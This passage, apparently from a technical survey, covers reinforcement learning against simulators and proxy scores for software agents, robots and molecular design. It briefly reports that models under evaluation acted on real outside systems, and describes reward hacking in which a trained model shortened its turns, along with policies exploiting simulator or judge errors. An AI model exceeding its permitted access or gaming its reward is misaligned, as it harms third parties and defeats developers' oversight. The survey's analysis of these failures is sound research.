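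The proof excludes such cases by assuming that the bias depends only on a rollout's true score, so two programs that deserve the same score must also be equally overrated. It also requires real examples at every score level. If the rarest level makes up one pair in 1,000 instead of one in 10, the same guarantee takes about 100 times as many updates.

A fault that earns extra reward will become more common during training, which makes it easier to find. Once it appears in 10% of rollouts, eight real executions per update would include at least one faulty rollout in 57% of updates, and the real score would count directly against that rollout. By then, however, the agent will have learned the habit. A fault that earns no extra reward could stay at one in 1,000 rollouts throughout training and reach users unnoticed.

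Executing the rollouts most likely to cause harm, such as all those that delete files or send messages, would be a more efficient remedy than adding random checks. The developer should keep these rollouts out of the data for the curve, since an unrepresentative sample would distort the average. The true score must also reflect the harm, which a leaderboard percentile doesn't do if the program damages something outside the competition.

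### Keeping unfinished agents off real systems

Besides reducing expense, simulation keeps an agent's mistakes during training from affecting real websites. The DreamGym paper notes that some actions on a real website, such as deleting an item, can't be undone, and that most sites can't be reliably reset. Agents make many thousands of attempts during training, and the early ones are often poor.

Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that models under test had acted on real outside systems that year, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. These cases came from evaluations and internal use, so they aren't direct evidence about training. But the same risk applies whenever an agent can reach a live system, and cheaper rollouts would increase it by allowing more attempts.

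Having a language model invent the software's replies removes this danger because the agent's actions never leave the simulation. An isolated copy of the software also removes it and gives more accurate replies, so safety alone is a reason to use a language model only when nobody can build such a copy. An isolated copy can also supply the real results that World Model RL uses for its correction. With a live website, the developer would have to get those results from old recordings or limit the agent to actions it can reverse.

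An agent can also use a world model to check a risky action before taking it. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and can't be undone, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first and buy only if the simulator predicted success. With at most two checks per task, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 32.4% and GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.3%. With up to 50 checks, GPT-4o's rate rose further to 36.7%, but GPT-5's was only 51.5%, probably because repeated checks led the agent into situations that the simulator predicted less well.

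## Robots: real trials and learned simulators

A coding agent can start every attempt in a fresh copy of its sandbox, but when a robot knocks over a cup, someone has to clean up and put the cup back before the next trial. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) say in *VLAW* that resetting the scene and watching the robot take significant human labour. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) add that trials wear down the hardware and risk accidents, and that failures are frequent early in training.

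Running trials in parallel takes more arms, and a robot may need a great many trials. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that QT-Opt, an early project, used more than 580,000 real grasps to learn to pick up objects. At half a minute per grasp, one arm would need about 200 days without a break.

### What GRPO would need

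Training a robot with 200 GRPO updates, each using eight attempts at eight tasks, would take 12,800 trials. With the five-minute trials and the $50 an hour assumed earlier for an arm and its operator, each update would take one arm more than five hours. The whole run would take 1,067 hours and cost about $53,000. Ten arms would cut the time to 107 hours but wouldn't reduce the cost.

GRPO also compares attempts that start from the same situation. Software can restore it exactly, but with a real robot an operator has to put each object back by hand, and small differences in placement add noise to the comparison.

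Running fewer trials gives GRPO too little to learn from. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) limited each method to 2,500 trials per group of ten tasks in LIBERO, a set of manipulation tasks in a physics simulator. GRPO raised the average success rate only from 40.5% to 44.6%. On a real arm, 2,500 five-minute trials would take more than 200 hours.

Many vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, present a second obstacle, unrelated to expense. They generate actions by flow matching, as video generators do, so they don't readily provide the action probabilities that GRPO needs. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to avoid such methods. This obstacle is easier to get around than the number of trials, because developers can add random noise at each step, as Flow-GRPO does for video. Jiang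 and colleagues trained one flow-matching robot model this way.

### Demonstrations

Most VLA models learn by imitation. An operator steers the robot through the task by remote control, and the model learns to reproduce the recorded actions, so the robot doesn't have to run an unfinished policy during training. But the demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from mistakes, so the model's errors compound. The model also learns to work at the operator's pace.

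*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared robots trained only by imitation with robots that also learned from their own attempts, using the same amount of human data for both. Across 12 assembly and handling tasks, imitation succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average, and a trial took about 9.6 seconds. The paper's system, HIL-SERL, which added learning from the robot's own attempts, succeeded every time and took 5.4 seconds.

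### Old trials and human corrections

HIL-SERL keeps every step of every trial and trains on it repeatedly. It can do this because it learns a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the future reward of taking action *a* in situation *s*. Training reduces the error

$$L_Q = \big(Q(s,a) - [\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\,]\big)^2$$

where *r* is the reward the robot received, *s*′ is the situation that followed and *a*′ is the action the current policy would choose there. The constant γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A recorded step shows how the world responded to an action, which doesn't depend on who chose the action. An old trial or a human demonstration is therefore still usable, without the probability ratios that cause trouble for language models.

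Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. An image classifier, trained on about five minutes of recorded examples, decides whether each attempt has succeeded. An operator watches the robot practise and, when it gets stuck, takes over with a hand-held controller. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and corrections, and half from the robot's practice. The operator has to keep the corrections short, because long ones that end in success make *Q* too high for the situations that led to them.

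| Task | Hours of training | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 2.0 | 49.7% | 100% |

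(The Jenga task used 30 demonstrations and no live corrections, since nobody can correct a whip in flight.)

At $50 an hour, two hours of practice cost about $100, so real trials can be quite affordable for a single short task if the method reuses their data. But each of these policies learned only one task, usually one that takes less than ten seconds, and an operator had to supervise throughout. A model meant to do hundreds of household tasks would need this supervised practice for each one.

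The perfect scores may also be hard to reproduce elsewhere. In *WorldSample*, Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran HIL-SERL on five tasks with a different arm. After 83 minutes of training, it averaged 56% across the tasks and only 10% on the hardest, moving a ring from one peg to another. They were testing a rival method, so they had less reason to tune HIL-SERL. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a more recent method, still relies on 20 demonstrations and live corrections.

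### Practice on longer tasks

RECAP, a method from Amin and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, trains a large vision-language-action model on tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, with time limits of 200 to 600 seconds. The robot attempts the task, people mark each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct it.

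A second model, the value function *V*, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain before success. It expresses this as a negative number, and failed attempts get a large penalty. The advantage of what the robot did over the next *N* steps is then

$$A = -N + V(\text{later}) - V(\text{now})$$

Suppose *V* predicts 100 remaining steps when the robot reaches for the coffee filter holder. If, 50 steps later, it predicts 30, the advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, so the robot is ahead of schedule. If the robot fumbles the holder and *V* instead predicts 90, the advantage is −40.

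RECAP adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input, depending on whether *A* exceeds a threshold for the task. The model then learns by imitation from all the data, including failures, demonstrations and attempts by older versions. After training, the developer always supplies "Advantage: positive" to prompt the better kind of action. *V* replaces GRPO's group average, so no two trials have to start from the same situation.

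On the diverse laundry and espresso tasks, RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. A policy-gradient method trained on the same robot data did worse.

Much of the improvement came from very few policy updates, and a single round of collecting data and training was often enough. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes this kind of batch learning for VLA models as an alternative to standard online methods, which need many samples and can be unstable. The data are on-policy when the robot collects them but become off-policy during training.

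Corrections alone would not have been enough. Amin and colleagues explain that taking over disrupts the robot's movement, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections don't teach subtle qualities such as speed. DAgger's guarantee assumes that the expert always gives good advice, but an operator who takes over halfway through a fold may not. RECAP nevertheless labels every correction as positive.

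### Physics simulators

A hand-built simulator replaces the robot and its surroundings with equations. Engineers specify the shape, weight and friction of each object, and the software can then run many copies in parallel and reset them immediately, without breaking anything.

Simulations differ from reality in ways that can make a trained policy fail. Rendered objects look different from real ones, and because simulated friction is approximate, a grasp that holds in simulation can slip on a real robot. Developers often vary the colours, lighting and physical constants at random so that the policy learns to cope with these differences. Sharma and colleagues credit this approach with notable successes in walking and handling rigid objects. Cloth and other deformable materials remain hard to simulate, and someone has to build each new scene.

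They measured the gap using SIMPLER, a simulator built to resemble a particular real robot arm and its tasks. They trained a policy in it by reinforcement learning, including practice in close copies of the four real test scenes. Average success on the real robot rose from 28.5% to 45%, so the simulator helped despite its flaws, but the policy still failed more than half the time even with that practice.

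### One round inside a learned simulator

World-Gymnast replaces the equations with a 600-million-parameter video model that has learned from recordings of real robots. Training on one task works as follows.

The developer supplies a photograph of the scene and an instruction, such as "put the eggplant into the blue sink". The VLA model takes these as input and outputs a short series of movements. The video model then generates the frames the camera would record if the arm made those movements. The VLA model uses the latest generated frame to select its next movements, and the process repeats for up to 40 steps. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, then scores the finished video, giving a reward of 1 if the eggplant ended up in the sink and 0 otherwise.

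Eight such videos make a GRPO group, and their rewards update the policy before the next round.

Training took one to two days on four GPUs, or 96 to 192 GPU-hours. At $5 per GPU-hour, that is $480 to $960. Sharma and colleagues then tested the policy on a real arm:

| Task | Imitation | Physics simulator | Imitating generated successes | World-Gymnast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 30% | 58% |
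| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 60% | 62% |
| Eggplant into the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 10% | 72% |
| Eggplant into the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 17% | 78% |

World-Gymnast hadn't trained on these four scenes. The comparison with the physics simulator isn't quite equal, because the starting policy almost never completed most tasks in the simulator, so the team had to give it partial rewards instead of a simple pass or fail.

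The fourth column shows a policy trained to imitate successful rollouts from the same video model, which did hardly better than the starting policy. Sharma and colleagues suggest that imitation is more vulnerable than GRPO to false successes in the generated videos. GRPO has some protection because it cancels any error that raises all the scores in a group equally.

A learned simulator can also start from any photograph that resembles its training data. When further training used one photograph of the real test scene for each task, success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but performance on the other tasks generally got worse.

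### Why learned simulators are over-optimistic

Most recordings of robots are successful demonstrations, so when the gripper closes around a block, the block nearly always comes up with it. A video model trained on these recordings may therefore show the block rising even when the gripper has closed slightly to one side of it. The policy is then rewarded for a grasp that would fail. As with predicted results for agents, more rollouts don't average out this bias.

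Guo and colleagues tested a video model on 50 short recordings of a real robot arm touching objects, 30 of them successful and 20 not. They gave the model the recorded actions and checked whether the generated outcome matched the real one. After extra training on demonstrations alone, the model showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. When they added the policy's own real rollouts to the training data, it showed only one failure as a success, but the number of real successes it showed as failures rose from two to four.

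The difference matters most when the policy is weak. If a policy succeeds in 20% of real attempts and the simulators make errors at these rates, the first simulator would show success in about 63% of attempts, and 70% of those successes would be false. The second would show success in about 21%, and 19% of those would be false. The error rates are rough because the test included only 20 failures.

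### Feeding real failures back

Guo and colleagues built their method, VLAW, around this correction. They trained the policy on 25 demonstrations per task, then ran it 50 times per task on a real arm. They added all of these rollouts, successful and failed, to the video model's training data. The corrected model generated 500 rollouts per task, a vision-language judge picked out the successes, and the policy imitated those along with its real successes. The team did this twice, on tasks that included stacking blocks, opening a book and scooping peanuts.

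The average success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points. A policy that imitated only its own real successes gained 27.6 points, and the generated rollouts added the other 11.6. So 100 real trials per task improved the policy more than 1,000 generated ones, but the generated rollouts still provided a useful gain without any extra work for the operator.

The real rollouts also have to come from a recent policy. As the policy improves, it makes movements that earlier versions never made, so the simulator has no examples of their results. Jiang and colleagues tested this in LIBERO, which stood in for the real world. They trained a video model on rollouts, trained a policy inside it with GRPO and compared several ways of allocating the budget. The figures are averages for two groups of tasks.

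| Rollouts used to train the video model | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|
| No training in the video model | 50.0% |
| 1,500 from the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the starting policy, then 1,000 from the improved one | 82.5% |

A thousand more rollouts from the old policy added 1.7 points, while a thousand from the improved policy added 6.7. Before the update, the success rate inside the video model kept rising while the true rate lagged behind. The gap narrowed afterwards.

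Errors also build up over a long video because the model generates each new stretch from its own earlier frames. Jiang and colleagues' method, WoVR, therefore starts some rollouts shortly before the point where the policy tends to fail, such as just before a grasp. Without this, the success rate in the last row fell to 79.7%.

Training with WoVR on three tasks per robot raised average success on two real robots, from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise AgileX arm. Each task had 30 test trials. With a stronger starting model, the AgileX arm improved from 34.4% to 56.7%. The weakest result was in towel folding, where success rose from 10% to 20%, or three more successes in 30 trials.

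For these real tests, the team skipped the second collection of rollouts because it would have taken too much effort, though their own experiments had shown that this small amount of fresh data was the most useful. Instead, they collected a single set beforehand from policies saved at different stages of imitation training, which gave the video model a wider range of mistakes to learn from. A second collection need not have been prohibitive, since the three Franka tasks used only 120 rollouts each and an attempt lasted 16 seconds at most. If resetting brought that to a minute, collecting all 360 took about six hours, or $300.

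### Using generated video as a supplement

Xue and colleagues' method, WorldSample, uses a video model only to supplement real robot trials. A real trial shows what happened after one series of movements. WorldSample changes those movements slightly, generates video of what might have happened instead and has a reward model label the result. The robot keeps practising while the video is generated, so it never has to wait.

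WorldSample trains the policy on real and generated attempts together, using HIL-SERL's method. Generated data make up at most 30% of the total, and less while the policy's choice of action is still uncertain. WorldSample also balances generated successes and failures to keep *Q*'s estimates from becoming too high.

Across five tasks, WorldSample averaged an 82% success rate after 64 minutes of training, while HIL-SERL averaged 56% after 83 minutes. At $50 an hour, the 19 minutes of robot time saved are worth about $16, which would buy three GPU-hours. Generating the video may well have cost more than that, so the higher success rate is a better argument for the method than the time saved.

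Its safeguards are harder to assess. On a task of inserting a block into a hole, the full method succeeded 95% of the time. Success fell to 61% without the limit based on uncertainty and to 76% without the balancing, but was 86% with both removed. Removing both safeguards did less harm than removing either one alone, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

WorldSample's video model also depended on data from the robot's real trials. When the model was trained on demonstrations alone, its frames matched real ones poorly, scoring 10.3 decibels on a standard measure of pixel accuracy. Adding the robot's own rollouts to the training data raised the score to 29.7.

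The next table brings the real-robot results together. The tasks and robots differ, so it doesn't rank the methods.

| Method | New real data per task | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-Gymnast, four tasks | none | 28.5% | 67.5% |
| WoVR, three Franka tasks | 25 demonstrations, 120 rollouts | 51.1% | 80.0% |
| WoVR, three AgileX tasks | 50–75 demonstrations, 180–210 rollouts | 15.5% | 28.9% |
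| VLAW, five tasks | 25 demonstrations, 100 rollouts | – | 39.2 points higher |
| WorldSample, five tasks | 20 demonstrations, about an hour of practice | 56% (HIL-SERL) | 82% |

World-Gymnast appears to show that a robot can do without new trials, at least when the video model has learned from a very large collection of existing robot recordings and the arm is a well-documented type. Sharma and colleagues also updated the video model with about 100 real rollouts per task, after which the success rate for closing the drawer rose to 95%.

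### PrimeSim

*PrimeSim*, released in November 2026, is meant to be one simulator for many robots. Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained its video model, which has 5 billion parameters, on 30,110 hours of demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. The model generates three camera views at about ten frames per second, and adapting it to an unfamiliar robot took only 100 to 200 training steps.

The policy received 200 GRPO updates entirely inside PrimeSim, using groups of eight attempts judged by a small image classifier. Its success rate on ten LIBERO tasks, where the physics simulator determines whether an attempt succeeds, then rose from 61.7% to 73.2%. PrimeSim's estimates were 60.1% before training and 71.9% after, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to exploit PrimeSim's errors, though a longer run might have given it more opportunity.

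PrimeSim also ranked eight policies of varying skill in the same order as the physics simulator did, and its estimates of their success rates were off by 2.8 points on average. A rival video model underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, so learned simulators can be too pessimistic as well.

Video models are still weak at simulating contact with objects. On a benchmark of how faithfully they simulate robots, PrimeSim scored 37.1 for whether the arm and objects move correctly during actions such as pushing, pulling and dropping. The five other models tested scored 25.0 or less.

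Davies and colleagues haven't yet tested a PrimeSim-trained policy on a physical robot, which they call their most important gap. *Physical AI* concludes that learned simulators are useful for generating extra data and screening policies but can't replace measurements of physical outcomes. Confirming a success rate of about 70% to within five points takes roughly 320 real trials, or 27 hours on one arm at five minutes per trial.

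## Scientific design with few simulations or experiments

A model can propose a thousand molecules in minutes, but testing them in a laboratory takes days or weeks. Scientists have many faster ways to estimate how good a design is, so a developer can usually choose between several sources of scores. Papers in this field often call all of these sources oracles, even the fast, inaccurate ones.

### The ladder of oracles

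*SciDesignBench* (Van Dijk and Vrkic, 2026) lists the running times of simulators from 14 fields of science and engineering. In *Reinforcement learning amortizes transition-state physics into one-step flow models*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) timed several ways of calculating the energy of a molecule. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for laboratory tests.

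| Source of the score | What it measures | Typical time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula or learned predictor | Drug-like properties of a molecule | under 1 millisecond |
| Approximate physics | Energy and forces in a molecule | 3–26 milliseconds |
| Approximate physics | Fit between a molecule and a protein | 1.5–10 seconds |
| Accurate simulation | Energy and forces in a molecule | 1.6 seconds, often repeated dozens of times per design |
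| Laboratory | Binding of short DNA strands | about $3 each, 10 days per round |
| Laboratory | Binding of proteins | 3–6 weeks per round |

Testing DNA strands is cheap enough for on-policy training, but it takes too long. At $3 per strand, 100 GRPO updates with 64 DNA strands each would cost $19,200, which is less than the robot run estimated earlier. But each round of tests takes ten days, so 100 rounds would take almost three years. With proteins, they would take 6 to 12 years.

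Slow computation can have the same effect. According to *ProteinZero* (2025), the usual ways of evaluating a protein design take minutes to hours, which makes online reinforcement learning impractical. Because of this delay, the project switched to faster models for evaluation. They predicted structure 26–87 times as fast and stability 236–760 times as fast, which cut training from months to days.

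### Training against a simulator

In van Dijk and Vrkic's benchmark, a model receives a goal and proposes a design to meet it. The goal might be a certain peak concentration of a drug in the blood. The model proposes a dose and an interval, such as 400 mg every 12 hours. The simulator then solves the equations for how the body absorbs and clears the drug, and returns the resulting concentrations. Leaving out some small bonuses, the reward is

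$$r(a \mid g) = -d(F(a),\, g)$$

where *a* is the design, *F*(*a*) is the simulator's result, *g* is the goal and *d* is the distance between the result and the goal.

A model can also use the simulator to revise its proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 met 23.8% of the goals with one proposal and 76.0% when it could make up to 20, seeing the results each time. Some of this gain comes from having more tries. Each new goal can take up to 20 queries, which van Dijk and Vrkic consider prohibitive for slow simulators.

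They therefore used the queries during training instead. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate designs that had passed the simulator, most of them found by automated search. They then trained it with GRPO, using groups of 32 proposals and the simulator's reward. The table shows how often a single proposal met the goal.

| Task | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a molecule's drug-like properties | 30% | 41% |
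| Choosing a dose and interval | 24% | 36% |
| Improving a molecule's fit to a protein | 42% | 59% |

On the first task, the small model narrowly beat the best large model, which scored 40% with one proposal. On the third task, the small model still solved none of the hardest goals.

If each update covers eight goals, 800 updates take 204,800 queries. For a developer who would otherwise spend 20 queries on every goal, training saves queries overall only after about 10,000 goals, though 20 revisions may well produce better designs. The training queries take less than an hour and a half at 25 milliseconds each. At 5 to 10 seconds each, they take 280 to 570 hours of computing, which many processors can share.

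Van Dijk and Vrkic saw no sign of reward hacking, and the trained model's molecules were chemically valid. But the same simulators supplied the reward and the test scores, so a design that exploited a simulator's error would have counted as a success. The formulas for drug-like properties cover only simple features such as weight and solubility in fat. A molecule can score perfectly on them and still be toxic, so a developer has to screen for harm separately.

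### Rollouts that run out of time

Some scientific tasks need a long series of actions before a simulation can score the result. In *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents mostly repair faults in scientific software, such as models of oceans or plasmas. To grade a repair, a checker rebuilds the program, runs the simulation and compares the physical results with a reference. On the hardest tasks, agents used up their budget before finishing in about 37% of attempts.

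Limits on turns and tokens reduce the compute each rollout needs, but they can distort the reward. Suppose four of eight rollouts finish with a perfect score and the other four hit a limit and get zero. The group's average is 0.5, so every token in the four unfinished rollouts receives an advantage of −0.5, even if the agent was close to a correct repair. The longest rollouts often come from the hardest faults, and they also contribute the most tokens to the update.

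Geng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way. The reward rose at first, but the model learned to shorten its turns to less than a third of their original length. More rollouts then hit the limit on turns, and the reward fell below its starting level. This is a form of reward hacking caused by the budget, since the checker was working correctly.

To fix this, they counted an unfinished rollout as zero in the group average but did not train on its tokens. After 30 updates, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.357 to 0.857 for one simulator and from 0.286 to 0.571 for the other. The tests had only 14 and 21 tasks, and the instructions identified the line containing the fault. The gains are still large, and the share of unfinished rollouts in training fell from about 40% to 7% and from 34% to 24%.

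Running the real simulations was practical in this case. In one representative update lasting 3,210 seconds, rollouts took 751 seconds and updating the model took 2,069.

### A proxy chooses what the oracle tests

When the oracle is too slow to score every proposal, a cheap proxy can choose which ones it tests. Khanna-Reiter and Grimm (2026), in *Oracle-Budgeted Protein Design with Stochastic Search and Iterative Imitation*, built a method called SILO around this idea. It makes ten rounds of 128 oracle queries, and each round has five steps:

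1. The proxy, a group of three small neural networks, trains on every protein that the oracle has scored so far.
2. The policy starts from the best of those proteins and proposes many variants, each with one to three changes. For each change, it picks a position and then a new amino acid.
3. The proxy scores all the variants and selects the top 128.
4. The oracle scores these 128.
5. The policy trains to imitate the changes that produced the best of them.

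The proxy's score for a variant *x* is

$$S(x) = \mu(x) + 0.1\,\sigma(x) + \mu(x') + \sigma(x')$$

where μ is the average prediction of the three networks and σ measures how much they disagree. Adding σ favours variants that the proxy is unsure about, since testing them is more informative. The variant *x*′ has the neutral amino acid alanine at each changed position. If *x*′ also scores well, the protein can probably tolerate a change there.

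The policy learns from its own recent outputs, as in on-policy SFT, and imitates those selected by the oracle's scores. The proxy never provides the training reward, so its errors affect only which variants get tested.

SILO's best designs had the highest average scores on all eight test proteins, though its lead over the next-best method was statistically significant on only two. Khanna-Reiter and Grimm also tested SILO with parts removed. The table shows the best score for three of the proteins, each scored on its own scale.

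| Version | Pab1 | AMIE | GFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural protein | 0.84 | 0.224 | 3.572 |
| Random changes, ranked by the proxy | 1.02 | 0.229 | 3.600 |
| Ordinary search for the most probable changes | 1.02 | 0.232 | 3.602 |
| Full search, untrained policy | 1.53 | 0.256 | 3.615 |
| Full SILO | 1.89 | 0.262 | 3.619 |

Training the policy made a significant difference on only one of the eight proteins. Most of the benefit came from a search method that samples many different combinations of changes and never repeats one. The oracle's evaluations still helped when the policy was untrained, because they improved the proxy and supplied a better starting protein for each round. With only 1,280 evaluations, choosing what to test next seems to matter more than updating the policy.

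In all these tests, the oracle was a computer model, which returned scores immediately and without noise. In a laboratory, ten rounds at 3 to 6 weeks each would take 30 to 60 weeks, and a measurement error could lead the policy to imitate a poor design.

### The highest scores are the most inflated

A proxy can be right on average and still mislead the developer about the designs it ranks highest. In this invented example, its errors add up to zero:

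| Design | True score | Proxy's error | Proxy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | −5 | 65 |
| B | 64 | +3 | 67 |
| C | 60 | +14 | 74 |
| D | 55 | +20 | 75 |
| E | 52 | −12 | 40 |
| F | 47 | −20 | 27 |

The proxy ranks D and C highest, partly because it overrates them by an average of 17 points. If the developer can run two oracle queries, the best design they find is C, with a true score of 60. With two more queries, they would find A, which has a true score of 70.

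The inflation grows with the number of candidates. Suppose the true scores and the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10. Because the spreads are equal, on average half of a design's lead over the mean proxy score is error. The top design out of 10 leads by about 22 points, of which 11 are error, and the top design out of 1,000 leads by about 46, of which 23 are error.

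The other half of the lead is real, so in this case a wider search still finds better designs. Widening the search can fail when the proxy has a rare but large error, because a wide enough search will find designs that trigger it. Training on the proxy's scores is riskier because the generator learns to produce many such designs, just as video generators trained against a learned judge learn to exploit its errors.

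When Khanna-Reiter and Grimm added noise to the proxy, SILO usually still outperformed the other methods. But the noise was random and averaged zero, so the test doesn't show how well SILO would work with a proxy that consistently scores one kind of bad design too highly.

### Testing what the simulator advises against

SILO corrects some of the inflation by retraining its proxy on the oracle's results. In the example, testing C and D would show that the proxy had overrated them. It would reveal little about A, which the proxy underrated, because the oracle never tested A.

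*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for a business that relies on a simulator. A shop uses old sales data to decide how much to order, and then demand changes. If the shop sells out, it doesn't learn whether it could have sold more. Updating the simulator on these results may never correct its error about larger orders.

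The loss can provably grow with the square of time. If a larger order becomes more profitable by another $1 each week but the shop never tries it, the total loss is about $50 after ten weeks and $5,000 after a hundred. On-policy data are the weakness here because they contain only the outcomes of actions that the current policy already prefers.

Finding such an error requires trying an action that looks worse, which costs money if the simulator was right. Parikh and colleagues therefore favour limited experiments, on a random sample of shops for a fixed period, when mistakes are expensive and demand may not have changed. In their simulation of vending machines, experiments usually did best when a change in demand affected many machines, while updating on ordinary sales data did best when it affected only a few.

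The same reasoning suggests that a developer should reserve some oracle tests for designs that the proxy ranks lower. World Model RL similarly executes a random tenth of its groups. If SILO tested 13 random variants per round, and 1% of all variants were good ones that the proxy had missed, ten rounds would have a 73% chance of finding at least one. But most of those tests would go to poor designs, so this is worthwhile only when the developer has reason to distrust the proxy.

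### Three cheap oracles with similar results

Sometimes an oracle that takes little compute is accurate enough to train on directly. Li and colleagues study transition states, the arrangements of atoms at the top of the energy barrier between a reaction's starting materials and products. The height of the barrier determines how fast the reaction goes. Transition states don't last long enough for chemists to isolate and measure, so chemists search for them with density functional theory (DFT), the accurate simulation in the table of oracles.

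Li and colleagues' generator proposes a transition state in one step, and the DFT search starts from there. They trained it first on known examples, then with reinforcement learning on groups of new proposals, replacing DFT with an oracle that takes less compute. At a true transition state, the forces on the atoms are zero and the energy falls in exactly one direction and its opposite, so the reward checks for these properties, among others.

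They repeated the training with three oracles. One, g-xTB, uses simplified quantum mechanics and runs on ordinary processors. The other two, MACE-OMol and UMA, are neural networks that predict energies and forces. DFT then evaluated all three generators on 200 new reactions:

| Measure | Change after training, across the three oracles |
|---|---|
| Energy difference from the known transition state | 57–58% smaller |
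| Remaining forces on the atoms | 41% smaller |
| Steps needed to finish the DFT search | 33–35% fewer |

This is stronger evidence than van Dijk and Vrkic's results because the final check didn't use the oracle that supplied the reward. If the generators had mainly learned to exploit each oracle's errors, DFT calculations would probably not have shown such similar improvements.

The result may not hold for every oracle that needs little compute. Li and colleagues first compared seven oracles with DFT, partly on structures the generator had produced, and chose three that performed well. They didn't train with the fastest one, which ranked structures least accurately. They also acknowledge that all three approximate the same physics and could share an error.

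A further test used 85 reaction paths absent from the training data. With the g-xTB generator, 50.1% of searches found the intended path, up from 27.7% before reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from searches that had previously failed to finish. The share that led to the wrong starting materials or products stayed at 18%, probably because the reward only partly checks which reaction a structure belongs to.

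The reinforcement learning took 138 GPU-hours, or about $690 at $5 per GPU-hour. It saves roughly 33 seconds of DFT computing per reaction, so the savings match the training time after about 15,000 reactions. Checking the generators on the 85 paths and a smaller set of 13 took about 4,465 GPU-hours, 32 times as much as the training.

### Laboratory results in the loop

Laboratory projects use far fewer rounds than GRPO would, and try to learn more from each one. Frey, Hötzel and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds in *Lab-in-the-loop therapeutic antibody design with deep learning*. In each round, generative models proposed antibodies, learned predictors ranked them, and the laboratory's measurements informed the next round. After about 1,800 designs, they had antibodies that bound 3 to 100 times better for all four targets.

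Cutts and colleagues at Google give a more detailed account of designing aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind to a protein. Language-model agents designed about 1,000 strands per round, analysed the laboratory results and revised their approach. The researchers did not use the results as a reward to train the agents. The table shows the share of new designs that bound to each of two proteins.

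| Protein | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin | 0.0% | 26.0% | 42.1% |
| Myoglobin | 10.2% | 3.7% | 33.5% |

The drop for myoglobin came from selecting for the wrong thing. The agents had relied heavily on one folded shape, which turned out to bind to other proteins as well. In round 2, only 19% of the strands that bound to anything bound to myoglobin alone, down from 75%. Tests against other proteins exposed the problem, and the agents switched to other shapes, which brought the figure back to 72%. A laboratory measurement can therefore mislead a designer too, if it tests whether a strand binds to the target but not whether it also binds to other proteins.

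The agents learned less than the rise from round 1 to round 3 suggests. The thrombin designs in round 1 failed because the strands folded incorrectly, and a more specialised system of agents took over in round 2. In a separate test of eight thrombin designs, the strongest binders were adapted from published sequences, while the new designs bound much more weakly.

Still, no available proxy could have replaced laboratory tests. Cutts and colleagues tried 12 computational scores on the third round's myoglobin designs, and ten did about as well as guessing or worse. The other two did better, but they measure only how well the DNA folds, without accounting for the protein it is supposed to bind.

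Where a large set of measurements already exists, a developer can train on it without waiting for new ones. *Aligning protein-generative models to experimental fitness with ProteinDPO* (Widatalla, Borah and colleagues, 2026) applied DPO to about 660,000 stored measurements of protein stability. This raised the correlation between the model's probabilities and measured stability from 0.55 to 0.72–0.73. SFT on the stable variants alone raised it only to 0.59, and slightly lowered it on two other datasets where DPO still gave clear gains. The unstable variants were therefore useful, because they show which small changes ruin a protein. When the team made 45 new designs for one protein in the laboratory, 27 were more stable than the original.

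Stored data probably work better here than in the video and agent examples because the measurements cover the most relevant alternatives. They come from systematic changes to 403 small proteins, so many of the variants a model might propose for a similar protein resemble ones already tested. Most laboratory projects start with far less data. In *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment*, Ibarraran, Chennakesavalu and colleagues (2026) adapt a protein model using rankings from successive experiments and report that their method needs fewer measurements than competing ones.

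## Safety training for robots and video generators

ProteinDPO learned from unstable proteins which changes to avoid, and making those proteins harmed nobody. A robot also needs examples of failure to learn what is dangerous, but its failures can break things or injure people. *Physical AI* adds that a failed attempt can leave a robot unable to continue its original plan.

### Reward with a limit on harm

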